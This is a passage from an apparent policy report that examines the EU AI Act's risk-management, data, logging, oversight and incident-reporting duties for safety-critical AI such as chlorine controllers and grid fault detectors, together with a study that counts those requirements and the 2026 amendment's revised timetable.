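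Organisations that each apply a framework alone can miss how these risks combine. One failure in 200 years may seem tolerable to a single water utility, but if 1,000 utilities accepted the same risk, the country could average five failures a year. If they all used the same supplier, one bad update could cause many failures on the same day, when emergency laboratories and bottled water would be in short supply.

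There are still good reasons to keep the framework voluntary. It has to serve banks, hospitals and power plants, and no single threshold would suit them all. The sector assessments showed that regulators have little failure data for setting better thresholds. A detailed rule written in 2023 would also contain little that applies to today's AI agents. Small utilities might respond to a long list of legal duties by producing paperwork instead of testing their equipment. Existing safety laws continue to apply, so a water utility remains responsible for its water even if an AI system controls the pumps.

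The case for flexibility is weaker for water than for many other products, because households usually cannot switch to a supplier with better controls. A utility that skips the work may face no consequence until people fall ill. The EU has chosen binding duties for high-risk systems. A more limited option is for US regulators to leave the methods voluntary but require utilities to report every time a safeguard overrides an AI controller, along with the cause and the software version. Other plants with the same controller could then act on the warning, and the sector agencies would have some of the data they need to estimate likelihood.

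## The EU AI Act: risk management as a legal duty

A company that sells an AI chlorine controller in the European Union will have to do by law much of what NIST only recommends. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document the work and report serious incidents. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

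The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Researchers can therefore judge this part of the Act only by its text and the preparations for it, because they cannot yet observe whether the duties prevent accidents.

### Which systems are high-risk

A safety-critical system can become high-risk through product law or through a list of uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, sets out two conditions for the product route. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. The list of uses, in Annex III, includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of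 water, gas, heating and electricity, so it would probably cover the power-grid fault detector.

Annex I has two sections, which determine how much of the Act applies to a product. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, the Act applies alongside their own safety laws. Almost none of it applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains. Lawmakers and regulators for those sectors are supposed to bring the Act's requirements into their own rules, as EASA has begun to do.

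| System | Place in the Act | Main rules | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Annex I, Section A | The AI Act and medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot arm in a factory | Annex I, Section B | Machinery law, with AI requirements still to be added | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency brake, driverless taxi, regional train, runway camera | Annex I, Section B | The sector's own rules | No common date |
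| Power-grid fault detector, chlorine controller | Annex III | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

The robot arm was in Section A until this summer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved machinery to Section B to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must now write the AI requirements into the machinery regulation, with a consistent level of protection. The law firm Cooley correctly lists machinery beside medical devices under the August 2028 deadline, but machine builders will find their duties in the machinery regulation.

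Medical devices stayed in Section A. Their makers can put the evidence for both device law and the AI Act into one set of technical documents and one quality system. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where device law or another Section A law already protects people equally well, so that providers can skip the matching AI Act duty without lowering the overall level of protection.

The amendment also tried to clarify the term "safety component", which covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure endangers health and safety. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation. The chlorine controller should count as a safety component even if its supplier markets it as a way to save chemicals, because underdosing endangers health. The law firm Paul Weiss likewise warns that realistic failure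 modes can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. But the amendment's preamble puts more weight on the purpose that the provider declares, so some suppliers will probably argue that such a controller is only an optimiser.

Providers of Annex III systems can also avoid the high-risk classification by concluding that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They must document their reasons and register the system, but nobody has to approve the conclusion before sale. The fault detector would probably not qualify, because its alerts can lead an operator to shut down a grid.

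### Who accepts the residual risk

Article 9 requires a risk management system that operates throughout the AI system's lifecycle. The Act defines risk as Guide 51 does, and Article 9 follows much the same steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It then reduces them in the guide's order of priority, first through design, then through safeguards, and then through information and training for deployers. The provider must also include data from use after release in the analysis.

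The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If nurses respond late to an alarm because the ward is understaffed, the maker of the monitor can warn the hospital about the danger but does not have to solve the staffing problem.

Some requirements of Article 9 would have helped in the earlier cases. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which would have forced SMIRK's team to decide whether its limit on repeated misses was 1% or 3%. Providers must also consider the effect on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. The residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall, which rules out a risk budget like CENTRY's, where a low risk from hardware could offset an excessive one from data.

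The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. It requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges. Since the provider runs the risk management system, it makes the first judgement.

The product determines who checks that judgement. For many medical devices, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, called a notified body, reviews the evidence before sale. The provider of the fault detector assesses its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require a notified body. A national market surveillance authority can demand the evidence later, for example after a fire. The people who live near the power lines have no formal part in the decision.

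Other governments have required more outside scrutiny for some systems. Irigoyen and colleagues describe how Canada scores federal projects that automate decisions about people, using 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. Projects at the highest of four levels need external peer review. The rule covers government decisions such as parole, but a similar threshold would suit a detector whose errors can start wildfires.

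### Data, documents and logs

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also take account of the place where the system will be used. For the fault detector, the provider would have to ask whether data from damp lowlands are good enough for use in dry hills, even though the data contain no information about people.

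The article also covers assumptions about what the data measure. A developer who uses healthcare cost as a stand-in for illness would have to write that assumption down, so a reviewer could reject it.

One sentence in Article 10 weakens the protection by allowing providers to meet the criteria with a combination of data sets rather than with each one. SMIRK's images as a whole included a child and a road worker, but the detector was trained only on images of three adults. A provider could argue that such data comply. An assessor should therefore ask for a breakdown of the people in the training data alone.

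Testing for bias can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The amended Act lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The amendment extended this permission to deployers, so a hospital could use such data to check a model for bias on its own patients.

Before release, the provider has to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11). It must keep this documentation up to date and available to authorities for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

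High-risk systems must also record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a model that reads scans, since a doctor may discover a missed tumour a year later. A log of only alerts is also little help in investigating missed faults, so the provider of the fault detector would need to keep some of the voltage and current data.

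### Instructions, oversight and security

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate. They must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so a provider may leave out an unfavourable figure and defend the omission later.

The instructions must also describe any changes that the provider planned at the time of the first assessment. Such changes, including retraining, do not count as substantial modifications, so the Act allows something like the FDA's change plans. A hospital that retrains a model in a way the provider did not plan may itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

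Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Providers also have to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For a chlorine controller, a safe state means a fixed dose, because stopping the pump as well would leave the water untreated.

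The Act generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for any other use, including safety decisions such as a remote assistant telling a driverless car that it may pass a school bus.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy, but the article sets no minimum. It is more specific about attacks, listing data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to deceive a model. The power-grid and train teams set aside deliberate attacks as too unlikely to matter. Under Article 15, a provider could still argue that a particular defence is inappropriate, but it would have to do so for each type of attack.

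### After release

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The amendment replaced the Commission's power to impose a standard template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Plans for a fault detector and a patient monitor can therefore differ, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans and spot weak ones.

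Deployers have duties too. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data they control suit its purpose. If they have reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health or safety, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Michigan's hospital took a similar step when it switched off Epic's sepsis model because of spurious alerts.

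Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete first report, so an unfinished investigation does not excuse a failure to report. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries.

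This definition leaves out near misses. If the chlorine controller requests a dangerous dose and a separate limiter blocks it, nobody is harmed, so there is no serious incident. A taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone would also fall outside the first category, harm to people. The provider may learn of near misses through its monitoring plan, but other users of the same controller may not. An authority could also best estimate a failure rate from near misses, because they are far more common than disasters.

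### Counting the requirements

In September 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues published a count of how much of this text addresses the ways AI fails. They used the numbering and the words "shall", "must" and "may" to split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate obligations. They then removed 7 that give permission, 6 that do not bind providers or deployers, 7 that only introduce a list, and 4 from Article 8, which only refers to the other articles. This left 87 requirements, all from Articles 9 to 15.

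Four raters then sorted the requirements into three categories: those that address a source of risk specific to AI, those that prescribe a process, and those that call for a document.

| Article | AI-specific risk | Process | Document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10: data | 11 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 11: technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12: logs | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
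| 13: information for deployers | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 14: human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 27 | 40 | 20 | 87 |

Of the requirements, 31% address an AI-specific source of risk, 46% prescribe processes and 23% prescribe documents. None of the 18 requirements in Article 9 mentions a specific source of risk.

The raters' agreement shows how firm these numbers are. The study measures it with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed share of matching judgements and $P_e$ the share expected by chance, then

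$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for the main category. It was 0.73 for documents, 0.66 for processes and 0.61 for AI-specific risk, which matters most here. By a common convention, substantial agreement starts at 0.61. If raters applied the AI-specific label to about 31% of requirements, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean that two raters disagreed on about one requirement in six. For one pair of raters, kappa on this label was only 0.46.

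The voting rule also affected the result. Each vote counted 0.33, 0.66 or 1.00 depending on the rater's stated confidence, so one confident rater could outvote three hesitant ones (0.99 in total). At least one rater saw an AI-specific risk in 44 of the 87 requirements, or just over half. The claim that only a minority of requirements address such risks is therefore reasonable, but the exact figure of 31% is uncertain.

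All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows consistency rather than correctness. Lawyers might read the same sentences differently. Schnitzer and colleagues are all affiliated with Siemens, which makes trains, medical equipment and industrial systems and so has an interest in how people interpret the Act. Nothing in the study suggests that this influenced the ratings, but a repeat by lawyers and outside engineers would provide stronger evidence.

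### Forty sources of risk, without drift

The raters also wrote down which source of risk each requirement addressed. Two researchers merged the raters' 107 entries into a list of 40 sources. Seventeen concern data, such as inaccurate labels and unrepresentative samples. Thirteen concern the interaction between people and AI, including automation bias and having no way to stop the system. Ten are technical, including data poisoning and weak robustness.

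The list is longer than the group's list of 24 hazards for the power grid, but it does not necessarily cover more, because some entries overlap. For example, "Vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" includes data poisoning and model poisoning, which are also listed separately.

The most important omission for deployed systems is distribution shift, which includes data drift. Schnitzer and colleagues found that no requirement explicitly addresses it. Drift was one of the four concerns that the driverless-train project could not show it had controlled, and it contributed to the false sepsis alerts during the pandemic.

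Providers can't ignore drift, because it is a well-known risk and Article 9 covers every known and reasonably foreseeable risk. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, and Article 72 requires monitoring. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the list of 40 entries as a minimum and warn against treating it as a checklist. A team that did so could miss drift entirely.

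The amendment has made the count of 87 requirements slightly out of date. It moved the conditions for using sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which the study did not cover. Three of the 40 sources, all about sensitive information, come from those conditions, so a recount of Articles 9 to 15 would probably give a lower number.

### Fitting the system or filling the file

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act deliberately leaves it to providers to identify specific risks. There is a good case for this, since a grid detector and a surgical robot fail in different ways, and the provider knows its own system best. A list of hazards fixed by law in 2024 would also have become outdated quickly. EU product safety law generally takes the same approach, setting broad requirements in legislation and leaving technical detail to standards.

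The danger is that providers learn to produce good documentation without improving their systems. A provider can hold the required meetings, record a risk as acceptable and change nothing in the product. The closest evidence comes from the US sector assessments that GAO reviewed. Most of them documented their method fully, but none measured the level of risk. Those were government reports, so the comparison is loose.

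The count of 87 cannot settle the dispute, because it gives every requirement the same weight. Printing the provider's contact details in the instructions counts as much as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy. Some process duties are also demanding. For example, setting a threshold before the test can stop a bad model from being released.

It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone outside the company checks how the file affected the product. An inspector could choose one hazard from the file and ask which design change it led to and how the test results differed before and after. A provider that had only filled in forms would struggle to answer. The fault detector, however, can go on sale without this outside check.

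### Standards that arrive late

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into methods and tests. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop them. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may choose another method, but they must then show that it satisfies those requirements.

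The first reference to a harmonised standard took more than three years. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced it on 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. It should fill the gap left by ISO/IEC 42001, which does not match the quality system the Act requires.

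EN 18286 is unlikely to determine how many pedestrians a detector may miss. Such limits fall under the standards on risk management, data and accuracy, which had not appeared in the Official Journal by then. Even those standards will probably describe how to choose a threshold rather than set one, because they have to cover uses as different as hospitals and power grids.

The delay costs some manufacturers money. Certain product laws let a maker assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker can do this only when harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. Until they do, it must pay a notified body to assess the product. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with individual product laws, which adds to the work of writing them.

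The standards will fill in much of what the law leaves open, so it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the process. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. A provider's judgement about residual risk may eventually depend on a method chosen by a committee, and the people exposed to that risk should be able to see how the committee chose it.

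### The new timetable

The study by Schnitzer and colleagues reflects the law as of May 2026, so its start dates are outdated. It gives 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act begins to apply in general, without the main high-risk duties |
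| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines due on combining the Act with product safety law |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a working regulatory sandbox |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance due on post-market monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Section A products; AI rules for machinery due to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

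FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date did not change. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they have little practical effect on safety-critical systems so far because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start later.

The transition also gives makers an incentive to start selling before the duties begin and then avoid significant design changes. Except for systems intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers new units of the same model, so a maker that sells one patient monitor in July 2028 can keep selling that model for years without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

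A maker in this position has a reason not to improve an ageing model, since a significant design change could trigger the full set of duties. Drift makes this worse, because an unchanged model can become less accurate. The Commission could reduce the problem by explaining which retraining counts as a significant design change, so that makers do not avoid routine corrections out of caution. Hospitals can also protect themselves by requiring compliance in their contracts before the law does.

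### Sandboxes and tests in the real world

A regulatory sandbox lets a provider develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before release. The provider and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the aims, methods, conditions and duration, and that may include real-world testing. A provider unsure what an "acceptable" residual risk means has a chance to find out before the product is finished.

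The amendment moved the deadline for member states to have a sandbox running from August 2026 to August 2027. A sandbox that opens at the new deadline will have four months before the duties for the fault detector start. That is enough time to review a risk file, but it may not include a storm season or enough real faults to measure a miss rate. Sandboxes that open earlier will be more useful, particularly if they publish which requirements providers found hardest to meet.

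Cars, trains and aircraft can use these sandboxes only once their own sector's law includes the Act's requirements. The amendment separately lets a member state allow real-world tests of AI in these and other Section B products, after notifying the Commission of its framework for the tests. The provider and the responsible authority must agree on a test plan, and the sector's existing safety rules still apply. A developer of a driverless regional train could use such a test to run its obstacle detector in shadow mode and compare it with the driver.

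These tests would produce the most useful evidence if authorities brought their own test data. In a sandbox for the fault detector, the authority could hold back recordings from a grid the provider had never seen, add known faults, and count how many the detector missed. It could then compare the result with the accuracy stated in the provider's draft instructions. A large shortfall would show that the documentation made the detector look better than it was, while there was still time to fix the detector.
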